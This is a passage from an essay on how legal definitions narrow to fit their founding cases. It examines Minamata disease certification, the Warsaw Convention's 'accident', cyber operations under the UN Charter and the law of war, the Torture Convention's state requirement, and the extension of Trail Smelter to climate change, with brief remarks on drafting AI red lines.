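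So the defence justifies asking for more evidence than numbness alone, but that evidence need not be a second sign, because proof that someone ate heavily polluted fish can also make mercury the likely cause.

### What the courts decided

In October 2004 the Supreme Court held the state responsible for the spread of the disease after January 1960 (*Top court holds state to account for Minamata*, The Japan Times, 2004). The 2009 *Survey* says that the Court also found the certification criteria too strict. But *Xs v. Japan and Kumamoto Prefecture*, a law journal's summary of the case, describes a ruling about damages for the authorities' failure to control the factory's waste water. According to *A Minamata Verdict and an Administrative Travesty*, ministry officials told the plaintiffs that the ruling had nothing to do with certification. Their position was reasonable, since a person can win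 damages without being certified. Still, it meant that courts and officials could disagree about whether the same person had the disease.

The Supreme Court ruled on two certification cases in April 2013. One concerned a woman born in 1925 who had eaten local fish every day until she moved away in 1971. She first applied in 1973, but officials refused her because her only sign was sensory loss, mainly in her hands and feet. She was later refused again, and an appeal board did not reject her challenge to that decision until 2007. She died in March 2013. In the other case, Chie Mizoguchi applied in 1974 and died in 1977, but the prefecture did not refuse her application until 1995, according to The Japan Times' *Wider Minamata relief needed* (2013).

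In the first case, the Osaka High Court had asked only whether the criteria were reasonable and whether officials had made a serious mistake in applying them. The Supreme Court of Japan said judges must decide for themselves whether the person had the disease. It found no legal ground for reading the disease "particularly narrowly", and no scientific proof that sensory loss could never be its only sign. It kept the 1977 criteria as a shortcut. Under this floor reading, someone with a listed combination of symptoms needs no further proof that mercury caused the disease, and someone without one can still prove it in other ways. Kumamoto Prefecture then gave up the case, as Japan Press Weekly's *Court's designation of woman as Minamata disease patient finalized* (2013) reported.

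The ministry responded in 2014 with a notice telling officials who assessed such cases to look closely at how much mercury each applicant had taken in, and to rely on objective records as far as possible. Checking this is sensible, but few people can show how much they took in half a century later. In the worst years hardly anyone had their hair tested, and families did not keep records of their meals. Slow harm is especially hard to prove under such a rule, because people may not realise that they need evidence until long after it has gone.

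An appeal decision published by the Ministry of the Environment shows the effect. The applicant, born in Minamata in 1964, had eaten fish daily and had lost some feeling in both hands and feet. The decision upheld the refusals of certification because exposure had probably been too low, no one in the household was a certified patient, and the results of the sensory tests had varied. The lack of a certified relative is weak evidence against the claim if earlier certification decisions were too strict.

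Courts have since reached different results. In 2023 the Osaka District Court awarded damages to all 128 plaintiffs, who had moved away from the area, according to The Independent. *国が控訴｢水俣病訴訟｣本質は食中毒事件の新見解* (河野, 2023) reported that the state appealed and that the ministry objected that the reasoning was "not science". In another case, the Niigata District Court recognised 26 of 47 plaintiffs, according to The Japan Times' *Court orders damages over Niigata Minamata disease* (2024).

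In March 2026 the same court ordered officials to certify all eight people in the case about the 2014 notice. In the judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the court refused to count the absence of other signs against an applicant. It also refused to assume that everyone who lived by the river ate enough fish to be poisoned, so statistics alone did not settle the individual cases. Six weeks later the Fukuoka High Court rejected seven people's claims for certification, according to Pressenza (2026). Seventy years after the first report, a person's chance of recognition may still depend on which court hears the case.

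### Applying the four questions

The designated area is the clearer example of paradigm-case narrowing, because its boundary followed the places where the severe victims of the founding incident lived. The purpose of the compensation law is "prompt and fair protection" for people harmed by pollution, which would include those who ate the same fish in the next district. Officials needed some boundary, but they could have based it on where people caught and sold the fish.

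The signs are harder to judge. They match the founding incident, but doctors already knew the syndrome from factory workers, so the 1956 patients were not its only source. The law's purpose plainly covers milder victims. Doctors had a good medical reason to prefer a combination of signs, which makes the criteria defensible as a shortcut. But that reason doesn't justify treating the shortcut as a requirement and refusing to consider other proof, as officials did. The narrowing therefore came mainly from how officials interpreted the criteria.

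The panel wrote the criteria twelve years after the Niigata outbreak, so ignorance does not explain why they were so strict. The medical group Min-Iren (2005) says the government made the standard strict to reduce the number of people counted as victims. Min-Iren campaigns for the patients, and its claim is not proof of motive. If the claim is right, officials deliberately used the early cases as a convenient cutoff.

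### When an injury needs an "accident"

Air law excludes some slow harm in a different way, by requiring an event. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made airlines liable for injuries to passengers on international flights, up to a limit and without proof of fault. Article 17 restricts this liability to injuries caused by an "accident", such as a crash, that happens on board or during boarding or disembarking.

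In *Air France v. Saks* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a passenger who went deaf in one ear as her plane came in to land. The cabin pressure system had worked normally. The Court defined an accident as "an unexpected or unusual event or happening that is external to the passenger". Her body's reaction to a normal flight did not qualify. The Court noted that the Convention's article on baggage uses a different word, "occurrence", which suggested the drafters had chosen "accident" with some care.

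Twenty years later, in 2005, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the same approach to deep vein thrombosis. This is a blood clot, usually in the leg, that can form when someone sits still for hours and can kill if it reaches the lungs. Passengers and bereaved families argued that airlines had known of the danger, seated people in cramped conditions and failed to warn them. The Lords held that none of this was an accident, because nothing unusual had happened on the flights.

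On the four questions, this case differs from Minamata, although in both the people left out had less dramatic injuries than those in the standard case. No single crash prompted the Convention, although its drafters surely had crashes in mind. The requirement of an event comes from the ordinary meaning of "accident", and courts have not limited the word to crashes. *Saks* noted that some lower courts had applied it to terrorist attacks. The Convention's purpose also does not clearly extend to every injury in the air, because the Convention was meant to limit airlines' liability as well as to compensate passengers.

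There was also an independent reason for the limit. Airlines gave up the requirement that passengers prove fault, and in return the Convention restricted what airlines would have to pay for. States kept the word "accident" in the replacement treaty they wrote in Montreal in 1999, fourteen years after *Saks*. "Accident" is therefore a doubtful example of a first incident narrowing a definition, but it does show how one ordinary noun can exclude harm that no distinct event caused, including harm from ongoing conditions that AI systems may create.

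The exclusion matters more because the House of Lords had held in 1996, in *Sidhu v. British Airways*, that a passenger whose injury on an international flight falls outside the Convention cannot sue under ordinary national law instead. A passenger with a blood clot therefore lost both the Convention's easier route to compensation and any other claim against the airline, even with proof that it had been careless.

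## What is left out when a rule expects physical damage or a state behind the act?

Airline passengers with blood clots had no claim because nothing unusual had happened on their flights. Other rules depend on the kind of harm, or on who caused it. Lawyers have mostly applied the United Nations Charter's ban on force to acts that kill people or break things, and the main treaty against torture applies only when a public official is involved. Both limits match the events that prompted the rules, but there are also other reasons for each limit.

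### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, adopted in 1945, requires states to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against one another, but it does not define force. The drafters had just lived through a war that began with armies crossing borders, and the preamble includes the aim that "armed force shall not be used, save in the common interest". When the General Assembly defined aggression in 1974, its examples included invasion, military occupation, bombardment and blockade.

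The drafters of Article 2(4) knew that states can also hurt each other without armies, but they chose to ban only armed force. According to *Use of force*, a reference page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, they expressly rejected a proposal to extend the ban further. Because people argued about this limit openly, it resembles the exclusions that Amar thinks should bind later interpreters, although the word "armed" appears in the preamble and not in Article 2(4) itself.

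Foltz (2012), in *Stuxnet, Schmitt Analysis, and the Cyber "Use-of-Force" Debate*, explains why the drafters banned force rather than harmful consequences. States care most about the consequences of coercion, but the drafters thought these too subjective for a legal test. They chose to ban an instrument, force, because it usually has the worst consequences and because it is easier to ask whether a state used force than to measure the harm it did. This shortcut works well as long as the worst harm comes from weapons, but less well when a state can shut down another country's banks with software.

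The International Court of Justice had loosened the link between the use of force and physical damage before cyber operations became common. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, it held that arming and training guerrillas can be a use of force. In a 1996 advisory opinion, it said that the ban on force applies whatever weapons a state uses.

### The Tallinn test

In 2007 attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic, much of it from Russian territory. Michael Schmitt, an American professor of international law, recalls in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Symposium* that government lawyers across NATO were not ready to say whether this was an armed attack. In 2009 the Tallinn centre asked a group of experts led by Schmitt to work out how existing law applied. They published the *Tallinn Manual* in 2013 and a second edition in 2017.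 Many governments have borrowed from the Manual, though it is not law.

Under the Manual, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The Manual takes the phrase from the ICJ's 1986 judgment, but the Court used it to decide which uses of force are grave enough to be an *armed attack*, which gives the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51.

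For doubtful cases, the experts adopted factors that Schmitt had proposed in 1999. They consider how severe the effects are, how soon they appear, how directly they follow from the operation, how far it intrudes into the other state, and how measurable the results are. They also consider whether the activity would be presumed legitimate outside cyberspace, as propaganda is. The experts added other factors, including military character and state involvement.

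Most of these factors describe a bomb, whose damage is immediate, direct and measurable. Foltz explains that the more an operation resembles armed force on these points, the more likely states are to call it force. This approach weighs the features of the paradigm case rather than requiring them, so an operation can lack one and still qualify. But an operation that degraded a country's hospitals over several years would look weak on immediacy, directness and measurability, however many patients died.

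The incident that prompted the Manual disabled websites but caused no physical destruction comparable to a bombing. If the most recent incident always became the paradigm case, a wave of disabled websites would be the standard example of a cyber use of force. The experts compared cyber operations with bombs because they were interpreting an older rule that already had a paradigm case. Governments could likewise judge an AI disaster against an older example if they applied an old treaty instead of writing a new one.

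### Why Stuxnet was easy

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, was a computer worm aimed at the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It spread on devices such as thumb drives, because the target computers were not connected to the internet. It took over the centrifuges' speed controllers and varied the speed until as many as 1,000 centrifuges broke. Foltz reports that the worm infected more than 100,000 machines in 155 countries, but stayed inactive unless it found the equipment it was designed to target. No physical damage was reported outside Iran. No state has claimed responsibility, though observers widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel.

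Foltz applied Schmitt's factors to Stuxnet and found that, on severity, it was a use of force "per se" because it broke machines. The case on immediacy was weaker, since the operation came in at least three waves over ten months and the damage took weeks or months to appear. Foltz thought this should carry little weight given the physical damage. Schmitt told The Washington Times (2013) that the Tallinn experts unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force. They disagreed about whether it was severe enough to be an armed attack.

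If the worm had only switched the centrifuges off for the same length of time, Iran's programme would have suffered a similar delay, but lawyers would still be arguing about whether anyone had used force. The physical damage made the case easy, even though the attackers probably wanted the delay more than the damage itself.

None of this makes physical damage a requirement. SecurityWeek quotes the experts as agreeing that harm to people or damage to objects qualifies "at a minimum", so other acts may also qualify. Experts also find cases of physical damage easier to classify than governments do. Brazil observed in 2021 that no state was generally understood to have claimed that a cyberattack had broken the ban on force.

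### What governments have said

Governments have published more detailed views since 2019. CCDCOE reproduces many of them, and they differ on whether an operation can be a use of force if it causes no physical damage:

| Government | View |
|---|---|
| France (2019) | Possibly, depending on such things as the attacker, the depth of the intrusion and the intended effects |
| Netherlands (2019) | Cannot be ruled out if the financial or economic impact is very serious |
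| Israel (2020) | Physical damage, injury or death is the accepted basis, with room to examine other cases as practice develops |
| Norway (2021) | May be, for example if sabotage of banks or power grids causes severe or widespread disruption |
| Italy (2021) | Controversial, but arguable because computers now let states interrupt essential services without breaking anything |
| Ireland (2023) | May be, if it significantly impairs critical infrastructure |

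The United States put more weight on the familiar example of a conventional attack. Its 2021 statement compares the physical results of a cyber operation with those of "dropping a bomb or firing a missile", but it also lists context, target and intent among the relevant factors.

Ireland accepts that the drafters of the Charter may not have contemplated a digital society, but argues that interpreters should read the Charter in light of its object and purpose. The ICJ's 2009 judgment on the San Juan River offers some support. The Court presumed that when states use a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration, they intend its meaning to evolve. "Force" is such a term. But a court may hesitate to let a word's meaning evolve into something close to what its drafters rejected.

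ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that 27 of NATO's 32 members had taken a position by early 2026, ten of them only through a European Union declaration. It summarises a study by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, who found that many allies would consider severe non-physical harm, including economic harm. The study warns that silence on a point does not mean agreement.

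Agreement at the UN has been harder to reach. According to *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), Brazil, the Netherlands, Britain and Finland wanted the cyber security talks that ended in 2025 to produce specific wording on when an operation becomes a use of force. Israel and Russia resisted because states disagreed about the answer. The National (2026) reports that a proposed sentence on this was deleted after objections. States did agree that an operation that falls short of a use of force may still violate other rules, such as the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. The victim of a bank shutdown can therefore call the operation unlawful without claiming it was a use of force.

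### Keeping the threshold for war high

The best reason for requiring physical damage is the danger of escalation. If a government can treat an economic cyberattack as an armed attack, it may claim a right to respond with missiles. Finland raised the possibility of an attack that collapses a country's financial system, and said that any interpretation should respect the UN Charter's purpose of preventing the escalation of armed activities.

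This reason applies much more strongly to Article 51 than to Article 2(4). Most states regard an armed attack as a particularly grave use of force. They could therefore accept that shutting down another country's banks is a prohibited use of force and still deny that the victim may respond with armed force. The United States does not separate the two thresholds, so in its view, widening the definition of force also widens the right to self-defense.

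A few governments would nevertheless lower the threshold for self-defence. France would count attacks that cause substantial economic damage, and Singapore would, in limited circumstances, count a long outage of critical infrastructure. Schmitt believed in 1999 that an armed attack required physical damage or injury, but has since moderated that view. He also notes that lawyers have not settled whether a state can add up the effects of several operations to reach either threshold. That question matters when a harm has many contributors.

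The public seems to want a high threshold too. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider 2019) tested whether Americans respond differently to attacks that do the same harm by different means. Slides by Schneider, published by NSI (2018), describe what appears to be the same design. An enemy attacks a power plant by cyber, conventional or nuclear means, and the result is economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. Each means is paired with each effect, giving nine scenarios. The experiment measured support for retaliatory air strikes.

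*Escalation Firebreaks* pairs every means of attack with every effect, which separates how an attack happened from what it did. Americans were less willing to support retaliation by force when the attack was a cyberattack, even when they judged it comparable in magnitude to the other attacks. They drew a distinction that the ICJ had excluded from the law, since the ban on force is supposed to apply regardless of the weapon.

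The experiment is good evidence that the means of attack affects support for retaliation, but only indirect evidence of paradigm-case narrowing. People may have opposed air strikes because a cyberattack was too different from their picture of an armed attack, but they may also have feared a wider war or doubted who was responsible. They were asked about air strikes, not whether the attacker had used force, so someone could believe that the cyberattack was plainly illegal and still oppose bombing. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of retaliation, says that the reason for the result is unclear and cites other research in which people had similar psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism.

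### Lost data in wartime

Physical damage also matters once a war has begun. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". An army must not aim an attack at civilians or their property, and must call it off if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage.

*International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) compares how governments apply the words "attack" and "object" to computers. Of 24 states that had mentioned the meaning of "attack", six leaned towards requiring physical harm, twelve took a wider view, and six had not settled the matter. Only eleven had addressed whether data is an "object", which would make it something an army can unlawfully damage. Seven said yes, two said no, and two thought the question needed more study.

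Whether the expected harm is physical can decide whether the main protections apply. Biggio and Kastelic imagine two data centres on the same power grid, one running military simulations and the other storing civilian social security records. An army plans to release malware into the grid's control system. If it expects the malware to start fires in the buildings, everyone agrees that this is an attack. If it expects the malware only to delete the data, then under the restrictive reading there is no attack, and the army need not weigh the lost records against its military advantage. It would still have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

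On the wider reading, the army must count the lost civilian records as damage and avoid malware that spreads to civilian and military data alike. But if deleting military data would bring a similar advantage to destroying the building, the same reading may require the army to delete the data, because that would put civilians in less danger.

Israel defends the restrictive reading by arguing that "attack" has always meant physical violence. It would count a loss of functionality as an attack if the loss is expected to lead to physical damage, as when cutting the power to a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. It also argues that data is not an object, because objects are visible and tangible. The ICRC replies that the law exists to protect civilians, and that leaving their essential data unprotected would create an important gap. Deleting a country's medical or bank records could harm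 far more people than burning down one office.

The phrase "visible and tangible" comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which uses it to distinguish things an army can target from the general aims of a military operation. Lawyers now use the phrase to exclude data, although the commentary does not use it to decide whether computer records should have protection.

### Two uses of the same feature

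The four questions give different results for the Charter and the law of war. The Second World War was the Charter's founding event, and the Charter's model of force plainly came from armed conflict, but its purpose is less clear. A nationwide bank shutdown seems to fall within that purpose if the aim is to stop states from coercing one another by severe harm, but may not if the aim is mainly to prevent armed conflict. There are also independent reasons for the limit, since force is easier to recognise than harmful coercion and a high threshold makes war less likely. The Charter is therefore a doubtful example of narrowing, and Article 51 is even more doubtful.

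The exclusion of data from the law of war is a stronger candidate. The Protocol's drafters wrote after decades of aerial bombing, but their aim of protecting civilians easily extends to the records civilians depend on. The escalation argument is weak here because the war has already started, so calling the deletion of data an attack gives nobody a new right to start one. Wider rules would require an army to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, so a method that does less harm should usually be easier to justify. This weakens the possible objection that such rules would discourage armies from using software instead of bombs.

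The text still gives the restrictive reading some support, because "violence" and "object" are ordinary words with limits. Some AI laws set thresholds based on the amount of property damage, and their drafters should ask whether the threshold serves the rule's purpose or only makes the rule easier to apply.

### Torture and the public official

The Convention against Torture, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1984, does not require physical injury. Article 1 covers severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", that someone inflicts intentionally for a purpose such as getting a confession, punishing or intimidating a person, or discriminating against them. But the act counts as torture only if a public official, or someone else acting in an official capacity, inflicts the pain, instigates it, or gives "consent or acquiescence".

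The condition matches the events behind the treaty. The military government that ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974 tortured its opponents, and so did the regime that took power in Chile's September 1973 coup. Amnesty International was already campaigning to abolish torture. In 1975 the General Assembly issued a declaration against torture, which covered pain inflicted by a public official or at an official's instigation. Two years later it asked for a binding treaty, and Sweden supplied a draft. The final text is wider than the declaration because it also includes officials who consent or acquiesce.

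During the drafting, France argued that the definition of torture should describe the act itself, whoever committed it. Other governments replied that ordinary criminal law already dealt with private violence. J. Herman Burgers and Hans Danelius, who both took part in the drafting, explained in their 1988 handbook that the Convention was meant for cases in which the authorities were themselves involved, so that investigation and prosecution might not work normally.

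In *Recognizing the Egregious in the Everyday* (1994), the American human rights lawyer Rhonda Copelon challenged the result by comparing domestic violence with official torture element by element. A violent husband may beat, burn or rape his wife, threaten her children, isolate her and deprive her of sleep. He may do it to make her confess to an affair, to punish her, or to keep her afraid and obedient. The pain can be as severe, and inflicted as deliberately, as in a police cell. Copelon argued that lawyers treat such violence as less serious because it happens at home, and that a state which routinely fails to protect women from it shares responsibility.

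Defenders of the state requirement reply that other rules cover private violence. Assault and rape are crimes in national law, and regional treaties of 1994 and 2011 require many states in the Americas and Europe to prevent and punish violence against women. On this view, the definition of "torture" can keep requiring state involvement without leaving victims of private violence unprotected. Human rights treaties also mainly create duties for states, so it makes sense to ask what the state did.

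The reply only partly succeeds, because the word "torture" carries particular legal consequences. Article 3 of the Convention against Torture forbids states to send anyone to a country where they would be in danger of torture. In 1998 the Committee against Torture, which monitors the treaty, considered the case of a Peruvian woman in Sweden who feared the Shining Path guerrillas. It held that Article 3 did not cover pain inflicted by a non-governmental group without the government's consent or acquiescence. The next year it protected a Somali man in Australia who feared a hostile clan. Somalia had no central government, and the Committee reasoned that clans exercising government-like powers could count as officials. In 2002 it rejected a similar claim because Somalia by then had a transitional government. Protection could therefore depend on whether a weak government existed in the capital,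 even if the militia was just as dangerous.

The Committee has since made more use of the word "acquiescence". In a general comment of 2008, it said that a state is responsible for torture by private people if its officials know, or have reasonable grounds to believe, that it is happening and fail to exercise due diligence to prevent or punish it. The Committee applied this to domestic violence, rape and trafficking. This answers much of Copelon's argument without changing the text, although a victim must still show what officials knew and failed to do.

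Under the four questions, the Convention's definition of torture as written is a doubtful case of narrowing. The requirement that an official be involved came from the founding incidents, and the Convention's stated aim of making the struggle against torture more effective is broad enough to include private torturers. But the drafters had an independent reason for the requirement, since victims of official torture cannot turn to the state for protection. That reason does not justify a strict reading that excludes private torture the police know about and ignore, because those victims cannot turn to the state either. It would also be a weak reason to limit an AI red line to governments, since a company can build and run a dangerous system without any official's help, and ordinary criminal law may not yet forbid what it does.

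## Can a term outgrow its first case?

The Committee against Torture brought some private violence within its treaty by relying more on the word "acquiescence". The rule against cross-border pollution has expanded much further. It began with the fumes from one smelter, and the International Court of Justice now applies it to climate change, which has no single source. The rule was easier to extend than a treaty's wording because it belongs to *customary law*, which arises from what states regularly do because they believe the law requires it.

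### One smelter and one valley

The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, stood in a gorge about seven miles from the American border. The arbitration awards, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), record that its owner built two 409-foot chimneys in 1925 and 1927. The smelter's sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to about 9,000 in 1926. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and trees in the state of Washington. Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932, and the two governments asked a three-member tribunal to decide the rest.

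The United States and Canada had both installed automatic recorders that measured the sulphur dioxide in the valley, which is better evidence than victims of pollution usually have. But the tribunal still could not tell how much of the shortage of young pines was due to the fumes rather than to fires and logging. In 1938 it awarded $78,000 for damage to land between 1932 and October 1937. It gave nothing to businesses whose customers had become poorer, because it considered their losses "too indirect, remote and uncertain". The United States also complained about slag in the river but offered no evidence of damage, so the tribunal did not rule on Canada's argument that the case concerned only fumes.

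The tribunal explained the law in its second award, in 1941. It knew of no international decision on air pollution, so it borrowed from U.S. Supreme Court cases between American states. It held that no country may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause "injury by fumes" in another country when the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It also held Canada responsible even though a private company ran the smelter.

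These limits have different origins. "Fumes" came from the incident and from the treaty that set up the tribunal, whose preamble mentioned only fumes. The two thresholds came from a 1921 dispute about sewage in New York Bay, in which the Supreme Court said it should be slow to control one state's conduct at another's request. On the four questions, the thresholds are poor examples of narrowing because they came from a different dispute and had a separate justification. "Fumes" is a better example, although the tribunal had no need to discuss other kinds of pollution when the governments had asked it about one smelter.

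### Many chimneys

Acid rain showed how hard the Trail Smelter standard would be to meet elsewhere. Power stations, factories and vehicles contribute to it, and their emissions can travel very far and change chemically on the way. A government could measure the acid in a lake without knowing whose emissions caused it. Some lakes and soils also neutralise acid until they run out of capacity, so the damage may begin long after most of the pollution arrived, and the latest polluter may look like the only one.

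Lawyers also had to ask whether the total damage or each state's contribution had to be "of serious consequence". Suppose acid rain does $100 million of damage a year to a country's forests, and 50 states contribute equally. The total is plainly serious, but if the test applies to each contribution, every state can say that it did only $2 million of damage. The Trail Smelter tribunal never had to choose between these readings, because with one smelter they give the same answer.

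Governments mostly dealt with acid rain by making new agreements. In 1979, European and North American states signed a convention on long-range air pollution, with a footnote stating that it had no rule on liability for damage. Climate change looked like an even worse fit for the 1941 standard, since every country emits greenhouse gases and they mix throughout the atmosphere. But *Transboundary Harm in International Law*, a book on the arbitration and its legacy, includes a chapter on the arbitration's "surprising parallels" with the climate regime.

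### What the Court held in 2025

In 2023 the UN General Assembly, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the ICJ what international law requires of states on climate change and what happens if they fail to comply. The Court answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 in an advisory opinion, which does not bind anyone but states what the Court believes the binding law to be.

The UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025) records a clear example of paradigm-case narrowing. Some participants in the case argued that the duty to prevent environmental harm covers only direct cross-border harm, the kind the Court had dealt with before. They said climate change was different because it is cumulative and global. The Court's earlier pollution cases were little help in answering them because, like ten identical attacks on power stations, those cases fit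 a narrow rule as well as a wide one. In 2010, for example, the Court decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill, which involved one defendant and one shared river.

The Court relied instead on general wording in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which said that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and "of areas beyond national control". Those areas include the high seas, so the duty can't be only about harm to a neighbour. But this doesn't show that the duty covers harm with countless sources. The Court separately held that the combined acts of many states and companies can create a risk of significant harm, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share. In the acid rain example, this means looking at the total from all sources.

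The Court did not need to identify a single culprit because it defined the wrong as a state's failure to exercise *due diligence*, which requires using all the means reasonably available to prevent harm. The standard is stringent for climate change, though it demands more of states with greater resources. A state can breach it by not regulating companies' emissions, for example, but emitting greenhouse gases is not in itself a breach. A court can therefore judge each government's conduct separately, without working out how much it contributed to a particular flood. The state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies, so a court does not have to treat a company's acts as the state's.

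Causation matters when a victim wants reparation. Some participants said nobody could prove it because the harm is so diffuse, and others wanted courts to presume it. The Court rejected both positions and required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the damage. A claimant must first show that climate change caused the event or trend, which scientists can often establish, and then show how far a particular state is responsible for the resulting damage. The Court admitted that this link is "more tenuous" than with local pollution, but did not think it impossible to prove.

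An injured state can also bring a claim against one wrongdoer without pursuing the others. An uninjured state cannot claim compensation for itself, but it can demand that another state stop breaking its climate obligations, because every state has an interest in protecting the atmosphere.

### Dividing the bill

The Court said that several wrongdoers can share responsibility for the same damage, but it did not say how to calculate the shares. In *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ’s Climate Advisory Opinion* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tonmoy Halder considers this the hardest part of the problem.

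Suppose a flood costs an island $1 billion, and scientists attribute 40% of the loss, or $400 million, to climate change. If damage is proportional to emissions, a state that produced 5% of all emissions would account for $20 million of that. But the state's breach was its failure to take proper care, not the emissions themselves. If it would have produced four-fifths of them even with proper care, only the remaining fifth of the damage, or $4 million, comes from the breach. This last step is the hardest, because a court must decide how much a careful government would have emitted in, say, 1995. The Court said that when the exact extent of the damage is uncertain, judges may in exceptional cases award an overall sum that seems fair on the evidence.

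The Court also did not decide which states are in breach, or when a breach that builds up over decades begins. Some participants had wanted to determine the starting point using the rules on composite acts, which treat a series of acts as a single breach.

In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the opinion, according to allAfrica (2026). The resolution calls the opinion "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", as quoted in Le Moli's *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (2026). The eight opponents included the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia, three of the world's largest oil producers. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that the United States had pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution. The vote is good evidence that most states accept a wide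 duty of prevention, but weaker evidence that they would pay for a share of the damage.

Courts have begun to use the opinion too. Internazionale mentions a Dutch ruling that the government had done too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that is part of the Netherlands. The judges were therefore deciding what a government owes its own people and did not have to divide costs among states. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the General Assembly's resolution will become a reference point for future lawsuits.

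### "Commerce" in 1858 and 2009

An AI red line would probably be part of a treaty, and treaties are harder to extend than custom. Binder (2024), in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, notes that treaties tend to "freeze" the law at the moment states adopt them, while custom changes with practice. Lawyers can partly overcome this through *evolutionary interpretation*, which gives a term the meaning it has when they apply the treaty rather than when states wrote it.

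The leading case concerns the San Juan River, which runs through Nicaragua along part of the border with Costa Rica. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the river "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this covered boats carrying goods but not boats carrying tourists. The ICJ (2009) held that the phrase means "for the purposes of commerce", and that "commerce" has its present meaning, which includes carrying paying passengers. The Court reasoned that states using a generic term must have known its meaning was likely to change, and so presumed that they intended it to evolve. Lawyers had mainly associated this method of interpretation with human rights treaties, as *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011) observes, so the judgment made it more widely available.

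The wording still sets a limit. The right did not cover Costa Rican police boats on patrol, because ordinary policing isn't commerce even in the modern sense. Binder adds that the states' original consent must cover the new meaning, and that judges may interpret a treaty but not revise it. Hungary and Slovakia, for example, had agreed on a dam project but not completed it. Slovakia then dammed the Danube on its own territory and called this an "approximate application" of their treaty, an argument the ICJ did not accept in 1997. Evolutionary interpretation might therefore extend "harm" in a red line to a new kind of injury, but it could not stretch "physical damage" to cover lost savings.

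The doctrine has critics. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) reports that the international lawyer Marko Milanovic thought the Court was confused about what interpreting a treaty involves. The presumption about intention is also open to doubt, since the negotiators of 1858 almost certainly had no view on tourist boats. Judges who say the negotiators intended the meaning to change may be making that choice themselves.

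A general term often covers new things without changing its meaning, as "vehicle" covered the first car. Lawyers need evolutionary interpretation only when people have started to use the word differently, and usage can also become narrower. Suppose a red line bans "AI attacks", and after a famous disaster people use that phrase only for events that wreck machinery. A government could then argue that the phrase now has a narrower meaning.

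### Eighty-four years

The ICJ gave its climate opinion 84 years after the second Trail Smelter award. Some features of the first case disappeared much sooner. In 1949 the Court decided a case about mines in Albanian waters that had damaged two British warships. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States", a duty that is not limited to fumes. The expectation of a single identifiable source lasted longer, partly because the disputes that reached the Court usually had one.

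The Court traced the duty of prevention back to Trail Smelter, but it needed other sources to apply that duty to climate change. It relied on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific panel, for the finding that accumulated emissions cause significant harm. It concluded that scientists can work out each state's contribution partly because states must report their emissions under the UN climate convention of 1992. These reports played roughly the same role as the automatic recorders in Trail Smelter. The Court cited a 2024 opinion by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to support the stringent standard of care.

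Much of the harm happened while the law was still developing. About 42% of the greenhouse gases people emitted between the start of industrialisation and 2019 came after 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. A wider reading of the duty in 1990 might not have reduced these emissions much, since governments also fell short of their promises in the climate treaties. But it would have given victims a stronger legal argument three decades earlier.

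Other rules may expand faster, as the Geneva Protocol did, though it still took more than forty years for most states to accept that it covered tear gas. In *The Many Paths of Change in International Law*, Krisch and Yildiz (2023) find international law more dynamic than it usually appears, but they think treaties take too long to negotiate and amend to keep up with social change as national legislation does. The climate case suggests that governments can shorten the delay by collecting evidence early. States agreed to report their emissions more than thirty years before the Court used such figures to answer the argument that nobody could separate one state's contribution from another's.

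## Is a narrow definition an oversight or a bargain?

Judges could extend the rule on cross-border pollution to the climate partly because states had never agreed to confine it to smelters. Sometimes states do agree to such a limit. Drafters may discuss a whole class of harms and leave much of it out because some governments won't accept a wider rule. The result can look just like paradigm-case narrowing, although nobody has mistaken an example for a definition. The Genocide Convention of 1948 is a good test case because its drafters left detailed records.

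### From Lemkin's word to the treaty

Raphael Lemkin, a Polish Jewish lawyer who had fled the Nazis, coined the word "genocide" in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944). He used it to mean a coordinated plan to destroy whatever a group needs to survive as a group. Genocide, he wrote in the chapter reprinted in Equipo Nizkor's *Genocide* (1944), "does not necessarily mean the immediate destruction of a nation". He described eight fields in which an occupier could carry out such a plan: political, social, cultural, economic, biological, physical, religious and moral. On this view, banning a language or ruining a people's livelihood could be part of a genocide.

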